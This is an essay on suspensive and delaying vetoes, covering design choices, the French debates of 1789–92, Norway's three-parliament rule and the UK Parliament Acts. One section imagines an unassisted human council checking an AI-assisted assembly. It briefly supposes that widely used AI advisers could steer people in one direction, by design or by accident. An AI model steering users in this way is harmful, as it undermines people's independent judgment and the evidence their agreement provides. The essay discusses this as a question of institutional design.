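# Suspensive and Delaying Vetoes: Between Binding and Advisory Power

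## What a suspensive veto is and the body it might suit

A suspensive veto is the power to delay a decision for a limited time or until the people who made it confirm it. Kings, presidents and upper chambers of parliament have held such powers, mostly over new laws. *Presidential Veto Powers* (Bulmer, 2017), a guide for people who draft constitutions, traces the modern veto to the right of medieval European kings to refuse what their parliaments proposed. After the American and French revolutions, Thomas Paine and Thomas Jefferson wanted to abolish the veto because it let one person restrain the people's elected representatives. Alexander Hamilton and John Adams wanted to keep it because they feared what an unrestrained majority might do. A suspensive veto is a compromise between these positions because it delays the representatives' decision but lets it go ahead later if they still want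 it.

### One decision under five powers

Suppose a constitution lets an ordinary majority of the assembly pass a law that no later assembly may repeal. The assembly, which has 200 members, votes 110 to 80, with ten absent, to ban the raising of animals for food and to make the ban permanent in this way. A separate council examines the law and objects, perhaps only to the permanence. The assembly is the deciding body, whose decision is under review, and the council is the reviewing body. The effect of the objection depends on the power the council holds.

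If the council has advisory power, it can give an opinion but can't stop or delay the decision. It publishes its objection, and the ban becomes law on schedule. Ireland's president receives this kind of advice. Before referring a bill to the Supreme Court, the president must consult the Council of State, a body of appointed and ex officio advisers, but may disregard its advice. Bulmer points out that the advisers would hold the real power if presidents had to follow such advice.

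A right to a reasoned reply also requires the assembly to answer the council's objection in writing and give its reasons. The assembly may still refuse after considering the objection, and the law can proceed whether or not the council is satisfied. The reply gives the council a public record that voters can later hold against the assembly if its reasons were poor.

Under a suspensive veto, the ban does not take effect unless the assembly votes for it again, say after a year. If the same 110 members still want it, it becomes law and the council can do nothing more. That second vote is the override, by which the deciding body carries its decision despite the objection. Reconsideration is a fresh decision on the same question with a real chance of a different result. An override can happen without it, as when party leaders whip the same members into voting the same way an hour later.

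A veto with a supermajority override requires a measure to win more votes, rather than delaying it. The usual threshold is two thirds, as in the United States. With 200 members, an override takes 134 votes, so the ban is 24 short, and the council together with 67 members can block what the other 133 want. Supporters cannot overcome the veto just by waiting for time to pass. They must persuade more members or wait for an election to bring them in.

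An absolute veto blocks a decision and cannot be overridden. Under an absolute veto, the ban fails even if the vote for it is 200 to 0. ConstitutionNet's *Absolute Veto*, an entry in an online reference on constitutions, likewise says that complete consensus in the legislature cannot save the bill. Democracies rarely allow absolute vetoes on policy grounds, though Chile's constitution of 1833 did. Bulmer finds them more often where the objection is that a bill violates the constitution, since no majority, however large, can fix that.

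Writers use "suspensive" in different ways. ConstitutionNet's *Suspensive Veto* calls a veto suspensive if the majority that passed the law can also overrule it. Bulmer calls that a weak qualified veto and reserves "suspensive" for a veto that no majority can override until a fixed period has passed. The example is Ecuador, where the legislature must wait a year and then needs a two-thirds majority. This combines a delay with a supermajority veto, so a bill with 55 per cent support would never pass. The label matters less than who has the final say, which stays with the deciding body if an ordinary majority can end the delay.

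### Four settings of a delaying power

Powers that only delay still differ widely, mostly in how long the delay lasts, what majority ends it, whether the text may change, and who decides the second time.

The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, can delay most bills for about a year. The Czech president can return a bill to the Chamber of Deputies, but the delay lasts only until the deputies vote again. The usual argument for a long delay is that it lets passions cool and gives public debate time to catch up, which a week would do little to achieve. The reviewing body also has a deadline for objecting. According to Bulmer, presidents in the United States and Costa Rica have ten days, Ecuador's has thirty, and Finland's three months is exceptional. If the president does not respond, a bill in Argentina becomes law after ten working days, while in Benin it is treated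 as vetoed. For a reviewing body that works slowly, what happens when it misses the deadline could matter more than how long it can delay a bill.

The override threshold is the majority needed to end the delay. A simple majority means more votes for than against, while an absolute majority means more than half of all members, present or not. If ten supporters of the ban stay at home for the second vote, the ban wins a simple majority by 100 to 80 but falls one vote short of the 101 needed for an absolute majority. On most subjects the legislature in Cyprus can override with a simple majority, while the Czech and Bulgarian parliaments need an absolute one. Bulmer thinks these low thresholds leave the veto mainly symbolic when the majority is united, but possibly decisive when it is shaky, because a returned bill lets members change their minds without embarrassment. The same guide describes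 a design with two thresholds, in which a supermajority could override at once and a bare majority only after the delay. In the example, the override would take 134 votes immediately or 101 after a year. Bulmer knew of no constitution that had adopted this design.

Some systems have an identical-text rule, under which the deciding body must pass the same text again to override a veto. The second vote then tests only whether support has lasted. The rule also stops the assembly from compromising with the council, since a ban without the permanence clause would be a new bill with a new delay period. Where the text may change, the council can offer to give up its delay in return for amendments. Its reasons are also more useful there, because the assembly can act on them by revising the bill. The US president must return a vetoed bill with a statement of objections, and Bulmer values such statements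 partly because they show the legislature how to improve the bill.

In the simplest design, the people who made the first decision also make the second. A long enough delay may include an election, which gives voters a say before any override. Designers can also assign the second decision to a different body. In Colombia, if the president vetoes a bill as unconstitutional and the legislature approves it again, the Constitutional Court decides whether it is constitutional, and its ruling binds the president.

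### A check on decisions made with AI advisers

Now suppose that the 200 members have come to rely on AI systems for information, argument and advice, as have most of the people who elected them. This makes the members' deliberation an AI-assisted process. The council is an unassisted body, a group of people who deliberate and vote without using AI. The society keeps the council as a check on its largest moral and political decisions.

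Much of the thinking about how a society should take such decisions starts from the "long reflection". In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, the philosopher Will MacAskill said that once humanity had cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing, it would put off settling the stars and spend perhaps 10,000 years working out what is of value. Toby Ord, quoted from *The Precipice* in *For A Deep Reflection*, also describes humanity first securing its survival and then taking its time to ask which future would best realise its potential.

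MacAskill wanted as little as possible locked in during the long reflection, so a permanent ban on anything would call for a check. In another interview, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he said that AI systems would do moral philosophy and supply arguments, while humans would keep the judgment, or at least hand it over only gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell the machines to find out what is right and then do it.

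People can keep the formal right to judge for themselves but stop using it. In a November 2026 essay in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Stefan Torges expects heavy or even wholesale deferral to AI systems to become normal quickly. He argues that the systems would keep turning out to be right, and that people who deferred early would do better than those who held back. Even with no change in the law, members of the assembly would hardly ever disregard their advisers, though they would be as free to do so as Ireland's president is.

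One reason for an unassisted body is that if most people consult the same few AI systems, those systems could steer them all in the same direction, by design or by accident. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, MacAskill observed that people already go to AIs for political information and for advice on how they should act. That falls well short of showing that AIs steer them. But if AIs did, broad agreement would be weaker evidence that a decision is sound. Bulmer explains the supermajority override by saying that passing a bill again by so wide a margin shows broad consensus. That is a fair inference if 134 members have each formed a view separately, but if they have all relied on one adviser, they may share its error, and their votes may be closer to a single opinion than to 134 independent ones.

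An unassisted body also gives the society something to compare the assembly with. Suppose the assembly favours the permanent ban by 110 to 80, and a council of similar people, working from books, witnesses and each other, rejects it by a wide margin. Without the council, nobody would know there was a gap to explain. The gap does not show who is right, since the advisers may have taught the assembly's members something true or merely talked them into a view.

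Some people simply want a say that no machine has shaped. Torges gives this wish some support by separating two activities that are both called reflection. Learning means coming to more accurate beliefs, and people can sensibly delegate much of it. Becoming means changing what one values, which Torges argues nobody can do for someone else. An AI might correctly tell a man that with enough growth he would give up his wish for revenge, but he would still want revenge after hearing this. If he hands the decision to an AI, he must first choose between one that acts on his present values and one that acts on the values he would come to hold, and predicting those future values doesn't settle the choice.

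The argument supports people making their own decisions, but it does not rule out AI. Torges gives AI systems a part in becoming, as mentors, coaches or friends. The case for a body that uses no AI also depends on people being able to tell whether such a friend is serving or undermining them. Torges says they will have to learn this, and that auditing the AI would leave the same problem, since somebody must then judge the audit. People who have kept away from the AI could plausibly supply that judgment, though keeping away does not make them good at it.

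People also disagree about how long this reflection should take. Torges reports that people in the field now take seriously a reflection of weeks or months, because they expect AI to do most of the work. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes starting with a pause short enough to be politically possible, such as one month without frontier AI development, which the decision-makers could extend each time it was due to end. The paper says the whole process might take thousands of years if the humans in charge want to work through the reasoning themselves rather than defer to AI advisers. A suspensive veto would let others impose a pause on the decision-makers, who in this proposal choose it themselves.

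It is harder to say whether an unassisted body should have any such power than whether it should exist. Suppose the advisers have found strong evidence about what farmed animals feel, which the council would need years to work through without help. If the council holds an absolute veto, its unfamiliarity with that evidence decides the matter. If an override takes two thirds, the council needs only 67 allies to sustain its veto. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for passing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values in response to moral argument, once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. On that view, a binding veto for people who refuse to consult such systems seems to let the worse judge overrule the better one. Someone who rejects the handover can still see the force of this objection, because the council deliberately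 does without what may be the best source of information available.

Advisory power avoids that danger but creates another. The assembly can ignore the council's opinion, and on most occasions it would probably be right to, because its members have good grounds, from long experience, to trust their advisers over a council that relies on books. But if the advisers have given the assembly bad advice, its members will trust them just as much, and the advisers will have a fluent explanation of why the council is mistaken.

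## France and Norway: royal vetoes that lapsed after repeated votes

In September 1789 the French National Assembly, which was drafting the country's first written constitution, argued for three weeks over whether the king could refuse a law passed by the elected assembly. Almost all the deputies wanted to keep Louis XVI on the throne, but they disagreed about whether he should be able to refuse a law permanently, only until the nation had given its view, or not at all.

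### The debate of September 1789

Jean-Joseph Mounier argued for a binding veto on 4 September, on behalf of the committee drafting the constitution. He said in *Rapport de M. Mounier sur la nécessité de la sanction royale* that a king who could only suspend laws would be helpless against an assembly that set out to take his powers, because it could pass a law abolishing the suspensive veto and he could only delay it. Mounier also expected deputies to plan for the delay from the start, since they would know that persistence would win. If a law always needed the king's consent, he thought, they would be more careful about what they sent him, and he would seldom have to refuse.

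Mounier did not expect the king to block a good law permanently. Public opinion and the assembly's power to withhold taxes would nearly always make him give way on ordinary legislation, and his refusal would hold only when he was defending powers that the constitution gave him. The committee proposed the wording "the king will examine" so that he could consent a year later without losing face. Mounier's veto was therefore closer to a suspensive veto than the names suggest, though it would end when the king gave way to pressure rather than on a known date.

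Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a priest and the best-known pamphleteer of the Revolution's first year, opposed any royal veto, absolute or suspensive. On 7 September, in *Reprise de la discussion sur l'organisation du pouvoir législatif*, he compared it to a lettre de cachet, the sealed order by which French kings imprisoned people without trial. He argued that the power to prevent laws is not really different from the power to make them, because ministers could have friendly deputies propose whatever they wanted and then refuse everything else.

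Sieyès also argued that the king was more likely to err than the assembly. The assembly was large, elected and open to the people's influence, while the king was hereditary and irremovable and had ministers with interests of their own. Supporters of the veto said that the assembly might make mistakes, but Sieyès saw no reason to let a king who was more likely to be wrong delay its decisions. The same objection applies to an unassisted council that knows less than the assembly.

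Sieyès accepted that the assembly would sometimes be hasty, and he was willing to have a suspensive veto as long as the assembly held it. He proposed that the deputies debate in three sections, in separate halls, and then count all their votes together. This would keep a single mistake, rushed decision or speech from swaying all the deputies at once, and a section that wanted more time could take it. He thought a delay of a year or two before the second discussion was far too long, because meanwhile the country would go without a good law or suffer under a bad one. The plan is an early defence against shared error, but it works only against errors that arise during the debates. It would not protect against a misleading report that all the deputies had read beforehand.

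Jean-Baptiste Salle, a deputy from Lorraine, gave the fullest statement of the idea of an appeal to the nation in *Discussion sur la sanction royale, lors de la séance du 1er septembre*. He described the suspensive veto as a way for the nation to judge between the king and its representatives. The king would first give his reasons and ask the assembly to reexamine the law. If it persisted, he could suspend the law a second time and appeal to the people. The primary assemblies, the local meetings at which citizens took part in elections, would then vote yes or no on the law reduced to its simplest terms. Salle thought this would hardly ever happen, because the assembly would be careful and the king would not abuse his power if both knew the people would judge them.

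One proposal from 5 September closely resembles the council in this report's example. In *Suite de la discussion sur la permanence et l'organisation du pouvoir législatif*, La Rochefoucauld proposed an examining council whose only task would be to read the assembly's bills and return written comments. The assembly would always have the last word, but it would have to debate each bill at least twice more and wait six weeks or two months before taking a final decision. During that time, anyone could publish an opinion. Council members could never sit in the assembly, in case they gained too much influence there. On the same day, Jacques-Guillaume Thouret attacked a similar idea, a senate with only a right of revision. He said the representatives would always be sure of beating the senate, and he expected nothing good from the senate in such a rivalry and no generosity from the representatives.

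The Assembly voted on 11 September. According to *Discussion sur la sanction royale, lors de la séance du 11 septembre*, some deputies took the word "sanction" to mean the king's consent and others only his seal. The Assembly also refused to hear a memorandum from Jacques Necker, the finance minister. Necker's *Rapport du premier ministre des finances sur la sanction royale* advised the king to settle for a suspensive veto because he would be able to use it. Necker argued that an absolute veto would frighten the ministers who had to advise its use, and would lapse as it had in England. But he thought the suspensive veto had to last until a third legislature. If the king had to give way to the second, his ministers would never risk that humiliation by advising a veto. With a third still to come, he could consent freely when the second insisted.

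The deputies made the veto suspensive by 673 votes to 325. On 21 September they settled how long it should last. *Conclusion de la séance du 21 septembre 1789* records 728 votes for ending it at the second legislature after the one that had proposed the law, as Necker had asked, and 224 for ending it at the first.

### What an election tells the assembly

The Assembly adopted the appeal to the nation but not Salle's proposal for a yes-or-no vote in the primary assemblies. In July it had freed deputies from binding instructions, and many deputies saw such a vote as a way of bringing those instructions back. The nation would therefore answer only by electing new deputies, who could vote as they liked.

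Opponents on both sides saw the difficulty, and their objections apply to ordinary elections too. Jérôme Pétion, who like Salle wanted a direct vote, attacked a plan to let the king dissolve the assembly and treat the re-election or defeat of its members as the verdict on the law. He said voters might keep a deputy they were fond of even though he was wrong about the law, and might drop one who was right because they thought he could no longer work with the king. Mounier, from the other side, asked how many of the old deputies would have to be re-elected before anyone could tell what the people felt.

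The gap can be large. Suppose an election is held while the permanent ban on raising animals for food is delayed. Of every 100 voters, 60 oppose the ban and 40 support it, but only 20 choose a candidate based on it, 12 against the ban and 8 for it. The other 80 vote on taxes and prefer the governing party, which supports the ban, by 50 to 30. That party wins by 58 to 42 and passes the ban again, although most voters oppose it.

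Necker's and Thouret's arguments assumed less about the elections than Salle's did. Thouret wanted a delay of two legislatures so that the first impulse could die down and the public could inform itself. Necker thought enthusiasm was the main danger, and that a bad law was very unlikely to keep its support through three separate elections. On this view the elections only have to bring in new members, at a later date, who could drop the law, whether or not the results show what people think of it. If three successive assemblies pass the same text, their support is probably not a passing mood. All three could still be wrong if whatever misled the first was still misleading the third.

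### The rule of 1791 and the crisis of 1792

Under the Constitution of September 1791, the king had two months to reply to each decree, and he refused with the words "the king will examine", which Mounier's committee had suggested. A legislature could not present a refused decree again, but if the next two legislatures each presented it in the same terms, the king counted as having consented. Deputies could sit in two legislatures in a row but then had to stand down for one, so nobody could vote for the same decree all three times. This made real reconsideration more likely than when the same people vote twice.

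The assembly did not need the king's consent for taxes, its internal business, election disputes, the prosecution of ministers or proposals to revise the constitution. Military and emergency measures were not exempt, however, and no majority, however large, could shorten the delay. A legislature normally lasted two years, though the first, which met in October 1791, was to end in April 1793. A decree that the king refused in autumn 1791 could therefore not become law without his consent until May 1795. Jaurès (1927), in *Histoire socialiste de la Révolution française*, describes the whole division of powers as a work of balance and conciliation.

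Louis used the veto within weeks. On 9 November 1791 the new Legislative Assembly threatened French émigrés with death if they were still gathered across the frontier on 1 January. The king, whose brothers were among the émigrés' leaders, vetoed the decree within days. In December he vetoed another, which put refractory priests, who refused to swear loyalty to the new order, under suspicion and took away their pensions. Both vetoes caused anger, but the monarchy survived the winter.

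In April 1792 France declared war on Austria, and the campaign began badly. On 27 May the Assembly voted to deport refractory priests whom enough citizens had denounced. On 8 June it voted to bring 20,000 provincial national guards to a camp near Paris. Louis dismissed the ministers who pressed him to agree, and on 19 June the Assembly learned that he had refused both decrees. The next day a crowd forced its way into the Tuileries palace. The textbook *World History* calls this the Parisians' last peaceful attempt to change the king's policy, and lists the withdrawal of the veto and the return of the ministers among their aims. The king was polite to the crowd but conceded nothing.

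The vetoes would have delayed these decrees for almost three years. The Assembly got around one veto in two weeks by inviting national guards to Paris for the festival of 14 July. Some of these men joined the attack on the Tuileries on 10 August, after which the Assembly suspended the king and gave the force of law to the decrees he had refused. The June vetoes had lasted 52 days. No general election had taken place since the first veto, so voters never had a chance to decide the appeal to the nation.

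### Norway's three parliaments

Norway adopted its constitution in May 1814 and entered a union with Sweden the same year, under a king who lived in Stockholm. The king could refuse a bill from the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, but it became law without his assent if three ordinary Stortings, each following a new election, passed it unaltered. The Storting at first met only every third year, so the king could delay a law for about six years, compared with roughly one year for the House of Lords today.

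The first big test was a bill to abolish the nobility, which the Storting passed in 1815 and 1818 and the crown refused both times. When the bill came up again in 1821, King Karl Johan held troop manoeuvres outside the capital while the Storting was sitting. The members passed it anyway, and it became law. Karl Johan then asked for a constitutional amendment to make his veto absolute, which the Storting rejected in 1824. The Storting also used the rule to repeal a ban on lay religious meetings, with votes in 1836, 1839 and 1842, and to remove the sign of the union from Norway's merchant flag, with a third vote in 1898.

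The Norwegians had more trouble with constitutional amendments, because the three-parliament rule covered ordinary laws and the constitution had no rule on whether the king could refuse an amendment. From 1872 the Storting repeatedly passed an amendment that would bring the king's ministers into its debates, where members could question them. The king's government claimed that he had an absolute veto. In 1880, after passing the amendment again, the Storting declared it valid without his assent. The ministers refused to publish it, and the opposition won a large majority in the 1882 election, which was fought mainly over the dispute. The new Storting impeached the ministers, and in 1884 the impeachment court removed the prime minister, Christian August Selmer, from office. King Oscar II then had to appoint the opposition leader, Johan Sverdrup, in his place. Norwegians date parliamentary government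 from that year.

One question dominated the election of 1882, so it came closer than most to what supporters of an appeal to the nation had hoped for. It also bore out part of Mounier's warning, because a legislature that could outlast the king used repeated votes to take control of his ministers. But the legislature did not go on to the tyranny or anarchy that Mounier had predicted.

In May 1905 the Storting unanimously passed a law giving Norway its own consuls, separate from Sweden's. King Oscar vetoed it. The Storting could have overridden him with a third vote, but only after the elections due in 1906 and 1909. The Norwegian ministers resigned instead, and the king could not find replacements. On 7 June the Storting declared that he had ceased to function as king of Norway and that the union was over. In August the government put a single question to the voters, much as Salle had wanted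 in 1789, and they approved the break by 368,208 votes to 184. Norway then chose a Danish prince as its king. Its constitution still contains the suspensive veto, though votes by two parliaments are now enough to override it.

### The rule, the war and distrust

The French and Norwegian rules were nearly the same. In both countries, three successive legislatures had to pass the same text to override the king, though the delay was longer in Norway. The length of the delay therefore cannot by itself explain why the French veto helped destroy the monarchy in under a year while the Norwegian veto lasted for generations.

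War explains much of the difference between the outcomes of Louis's vetoes in 1791 and 1792. He used the same power under the same rule in November and December 1791, when France was at peace, and kept his throne. When he used it again in June 1792, foreign armies were preparing to invade, and he lost the throne within two months. Food prices and popular anger had also risen by then, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of war. The first vetoes may also have helped bring the war on. When the Assembly could not punish the émigrés, many deputies turned against the German princes who were sheltering them.

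Distrust also affected how people responded to the vetoes. Louis had tried to flee the country in June 1791, and the queen's family ruled Austria. When he refused decrees against émigrés and rebellious priests, many people thought the commander of their army was helping the enemy, and the reasons he gave could do little to change their minds. Norwegians were often suspicious of their kings in Stockholm as well, and Karl Johan's manoeuvres gave them cause. But their disputes over an outdated nobility and a mark on the flag put nobody's life at risk, so they could dislike the king's motives and still wait for the next election.

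The war exposed a fault in the French rule, which gave the Assembly no lawful way to end the delay early, even by a unanimous vote. Those who thought the camp near Paris could not wait until 1795 had to evade the veto or get rid of the king. An exemption for urgent defence measures would have given them another option, as would a power to override the veto immediately by a large majority, if they could have found one. It is doubtful that either would have saved Louis, since by that summer many of his opponents wanted him gone whatever he signed.

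Norway in 1905 shows that a delaying veto can drive an assembly to break the rules even without a war. The consular law was hardly urgent, and everyone knew how to override the veto, but the Storting ended the union rather than wait another four or five years. A delaying power depends on the deciding body preferring to wait rather than break the rules. A council with no army and no relatives among the enemy would attract less suspicion than Louis did. But if it could delay for years a decision the assembly thought urgent, the assembly would have a strong reason to abolish it.

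## The House of Lords under the Parliament Acts

The House of Lords could once block any bill permanently. It lost that power in 1911, after its Conservative majority had used it for several years against an elected Liberal government. The Lords can now only delay most bills, and the elected House of Commons has never broken the rules to avoid the delay.

### From a veto to a delay

The Liberals won the 1906 election by a landslide, but only 88 of the 602 peers were Liberals, according to Evans (2024) in *Two Houses go to war*. The peers blocked an education bill that the Commons had passed by 369 votes to 177, and then two later versions of it. In 1909 they rejected the budget, although they had left taxation to the Commons for at least 250 years. Evans, a former Commons clerk, argues that by cutting off a government's money, the peers were claiming a right to decide who governed.

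Two general elections followed in 1910, and the Liberals stayed in office after both with Labour and Irish support. The peers faced a credible threat that the king would create enough Liberal peers to outvote them, and in August 1911 they passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. It let the Commons override them on most bills by passing the same bill in three successive sessions over at least two years. A session is a parliamentary year, though the government decides when it ends. The preamble to the *Parliament Act 1911* (1911) presents the arrangement as a stopgap until the Lords could be replaced by an elected chamber, which no government has yet created.

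In 1949 the Commons used the override against the veto itself, as Mounier had feared an assembly would, though only to shorten the delay. According to the House of Lords Library briefing note *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005), the Labour government wanted to be sure it could nationalise the steel industry late in that parliament. Its bill proposed cutting the delay from three sessions to two and from two years to one. The peers rejected the bill in June 1948 by 177 votes to 81. The government then held an extra six-week session so that they could reject it a second time, and after a third refusal it became law without their consent in December 1949.

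Supporters of fox-hunting later argued in court that the Commons could not use the 1911 Act to amend the 1911 Act itself. In October 2005, all nine judges who heard the case in Britain's highest court rejected the argument. A delaying power that rests on an ordinary law can therefore be changed through the same override as anything else, unless the law exempts it.

### How the Commons passed the hunting ban

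The latest Act to pass without the Lords' consent is the Hunting Act 2004, which bans hunting wild mammals with dogs. The Commons approved the bill in principle at second reading on 16 December 2002 and passed it at third reading, their final vote, on 9 July 2003. The Lords had not finished considering it when the session ended that November, which counted as a rejection. Under the Parliament Acts, the Lords reject a bill if they do not pass it either unchanged or with only amendments that both Houses accept, so peers cannot avoid the override by prolonging debate until the session ends.

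The Commons took the bill through all its stages again on 15 September 2004. The minister, Alun Michael, told MPs that it was identical to the bill they had passed in July 2003, according to *Hunting Bill* in Hansard, the official record of debates. Hansard also records his proposed timetable, which treated the bill as having gone through committee without amendment, so MPs had no chance to alter the text. The bill reached the Lords the next day with a certificate from the Speaker, who chairs the Commons, that it contained only the changes that the passage of time had made necessary. The only other changes the Act allows are amendments that the Lords made in the first session.

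The Parliament Acts require at least a year between the Commons' second reading in the first session and its third reading in the second, and here the gap was 21 months. The Lords must also receive the bill at least a month before each session ends, and in 2004 they had it for two months. The Lords voted to regulate hunting instead of banning it, and the Commons refused. The Speaker certified that the Commons had met all the conditions, and the bill received royal assent, the monarch's formal approval, on 18 November, the last day of the session. The Parliament Act bars the courts from questioning the Speaker's certificate.

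The Act allows an election between the two sessions but, unlike the French and Norwegian rules, does not require one. The same MPs can therefore vote both times, as most did on the hunting bill.

The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), a procedural guide, puts the shortest possible delay at 13 months. Much of that time can pass before the peers object, because the delay is counted from the bill's second reading in the Commons. If MPs give a bill its second reading in November and the peers reject it the following June, MPs can pass it again that November and it can become law in December, about six months after the peers rejected it.

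The delay can also be much longer, because the peers may keep the bill until the second session ends, as a royal commission on reforming the Lords pointed out in *Making the law*, a chapter of its report. A government can guarantee the shortest delay only by ending that session early, which disrupts the rest of its programme. The commission still advised against a fixed calendar limit because it thought the awkward procedure gave ministers a reason to settle with the Lords.

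### Offering changes without losing the override

Despite its identical-text rule, the 1911 Act allows compromise through "suggested amendments". When the Commons sends the bill up for the second time, it may include a separate list of changes it would accept, without altering the bill itself. If the Lords pass the bill with those changes, it becomes law in that form. If they reject it, the Commons can still enact the original text.

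The assembly could resend the council the law permanently banning the raising of animals for food, along with an offer to let later assemblies repeal it. The council would then have to choose between a permanent ban and a repealable one.

The Commons made an offer of this kind on hunting, suggesting that the ban be postponed until July 2006. According to Hansard, one peer argued for the offer because that date fell after the last possible date for the next general election, so voters could have their say first. Peers had also debated a delay of three years. The two Houses never agreed on a date, and the ban took effect in February 2005, three months after royal assent, as the original text provided. Peers who opposed the ban therefore saw it take effect 17 months earlier than it would have if the Lords had accepted the offer.

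Suggested amendments are rare. In *Must MPs choose between improving the assisted dying bill*, England (2026) discusses whether MPs could use them on that bill and finds only four occasions on which the Commons had considered any. Neither House has standing rules for handling them, so in practice MPs can propose them only if the government provides time. The Lords, however, must consider whatever the Commons suggests, and a short list of amendments is much harder to talk out than a whole bill.

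### Money bills and the vetoes that survive

The Lords can delay a money bill for only one month. If they have not passed it unamended by then, it goes for royal assent without their consent. A money bill contains only provisions on taxes, public spending, government loans and closely related matters, and the Speaker decides which bills qualify. Evans estimates that the Lords receive between six and twelve money bills in almost every session, usually without controversy. The yearly Finance Bill, which carries out the budget, often fails to qualify because it also changes how officials administer taxes.

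The peers kept an absolute veto over bills that start in the Lords, which make up roughly a third of the total according to the political scientist Meg Russell's *A Stronger Second Chamber?* (2010). This veto is less important because a government that meets resistance can introduce a nearly identical bill in the Commons. The peers can also block secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under existing Acts, but they did so only once in the twentieth century.

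The most important exception is that the unelected Lords can permanently block any bill that would prolong a parliament beyond five years. The case for giving the Commons the last word is that voters elect it and can remove it. MPs who could postpone the next election would escape that check, and a year's delay would do little to stop them.

It is less clear how secure the exception is. Lord Bingham, one of the judges in the hunting case, thought the Commons could bypass it by using the Parliament Act first to delete the exception and then to extend Parliament's term. Several of the other judges disagreed, and no government has tried it.

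### How much time the nation needs

In 1918 a conference on reforming the Lords, chaired by Viscount Bryce, gave the classic account of the delay's purpose. It said a second chamber should impose "so much delay (and no more)" as the nation needs to express an adequate opinion on a bill. The Parliament of Australia's *Upper houses*, which quotes this passage, objects that somebody must then decide when the nation has expressed its opinion, and what that opinion is.

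The Parliament Acts avoid the problem by giving every bill the same minimum wait. This rule is simple but fits Bryce's purpose only loosely. People had argued about hunting for years before 2002 and hardly needed more time to make up their minds, while most people may never form an opinion on a technical bill.

The parties disagreed about the purpose of the delay when their leaders met in 1948 to discuss shortening it. Labour would accept nine months from the Commons' third reading, or a year from its second reading if that was longer, while the Conservatives wanted at least twelve months from the third reading. The talks broke down over this gap of about three months. According to the House of Lords Library's note, neither side would give way because Labour thought the delay was there to let each House consider the other's amendments, for which a few months is plenty, while the Conservatives,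 like Bryce, wanted time for voters to learn what was at stake and for public opinion to form.

The government agreed not to appoint the new steel corporation until after the next election, which still gave the Conservatives something close to an appeal to the voters. It never needed the shorter delay to pass the steel bill.

Under the Salisbury convention, the House of Lords does not vote down a bill at second or third reading if the governing party promised it in its election manifesto. The convention took its modern form in 1945, when a Labour government with a huge majority faced a Conservative House of Lords. It rests on the idea that the Lords' power of delay exists so that voters can express a view, which leaves little reason to use it when they have just done so in an election.

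The royal commission wanted to keep the principle but doubted that anyone could turn it into a precise rule. Few voters read manifestos, and hardly any agree with every line, so a party's victory is weak evidence of support for any single promise. Pétion and Mounier had made much the same point about elections in 1789. The Liberal Democrats object that the convention suited a Conservative-dominated chamber and lost its purpose when most hereditary peers left in 1999. In a 2007 survey that Russell reports, 66 per cent of peers said the Lords should not block government bills at second reading, but only 41 per cent said the same of third reading.

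Towards the end of a parliament, the Lords' power to delay bills gives voters the decision. A bill that the Lords reject with less than about a year to go cannot come back in time, so it becomes law only if the next House of Commons still wants it. Lord Stansgate, a Labour peer, told the Lords in June 1948 that they had no control over the Commons in the first three years of a parliament and would always have it in the last, so the whole quarrel was about the fourth year (Hansard, 1948).

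### Seven overrides and 274 defeats

The Commons has overridden the Lords seven times under the main procedure. In 1914 it passed Acts to give Ireland home rule and to disestablish the Church in Wales. The government suspended both when war broke out, and the Irish Act never took effect. The third was the Parliament Act 1949. A Conservative government used the procedure for the War Crimes Act 1991. Labour governments then used it for a new voting system for European elections in 1999, a lower age of consent for gay men in 2000, and the hunting ban. When the European elections bill came back in 1998, the peers rejected it straight away so that it could become law sooner.

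On three other occasions the Commons began the process and the Lords gave in before it was complete. The Lords accepted a bill on alcohol in Scotland in 1913 and two bills in the 1970s, one on trade unions and one to nationalise aircraft and shipbuilding firms.

A delay can end a proposal if its supporters are not prepared to spend a second year on it. The royal commission cites a 1931 bill on elections that the Lords rejected and no government reintroduced. Russell adds two attempts to limit trial by jury, which the peers blocked in 2000 and 2007. The government could in principle have overridden them in the next session, but by 2010 it had still not succeeded. These cases do not show whether ministers had changed their minds or had more urgent things to do.

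Most disputes are over amendments. When the Lords amend a bill against the government's wishes, this counts as a government defeat, which the Commons can reverse. If the peers insist, the bill goes back and forth until one House gives way. *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (Russell and Sciara, 2008) followed what happened after such defeats, and a later article by Russell gives figures for 274 of them between 1999 and 2006. Governments rejected the Lords' position outright in 42 per cent of cases and made very minor concessions in another 17 per cent. In the remaining 40 per cent, or 110 cases, they accepted it wholly or in large part. The Lords won more often on major questions than on minor ones.

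These proportions depend partly on judgement. Hansard records that a peer asked how many of the 65 defeats in the first two sessions after the 1997 election had ended in acceptance and how many in compromise, and Lord Carter replied for the government that nobody could separate the two completely. The 40 per cent also measures how often the Lords prevailed after a defeat, whatever the government's reason for giving way. Peers sometimes find a mistake, and ministers sometimes concede a small point to save time, so the threat of a year's delay accounts for an unknown part of the figure.

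The bigger cases suggest that a defeat in the Lords matters most when MPs are already uneasy. In 2008 the Commons voted by a majority of only nine to let the police hold terrorist suspects for up to 42 days. After the Lords objected, the government dropped the plan instead of asking MPs to vote for it again. In another case, the government tried to reverse a Lords amendment on religious hatred and lost in the Commons. In the 2018 article *Lords Brexit defeats are forcing MPs to face crucial choices*, Russell wrote that all the peers can generally do is ask MPs "are you sure?" Governments whose own MPs firmly support them can easily say yes. This fits Bulmer's view of vetoes with a low override threshold.

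### Why so few overrides tell us so little

The number of overrides, seven in more than a century, does not show how much the delaying power matters. A bill can also pass without an override because either the Lords or the Commons expected to lose and gave way early.

Peers know that the Commons can override them, so they often back down in the first session. The Hansard Society thinks it impossible to estimate accurately how often this happens. Ministers know that a determined House of Lords could delay a bill by a year, so they may soften it before publishing it or never introduce it. The Lords has less influence than its formal power suggests when peers back down, and more when ministers change or drop a bill in advance, but the public record looks the same in both cases. The French Senate shows more clearly how the prospect of delay becomes bargaining power.

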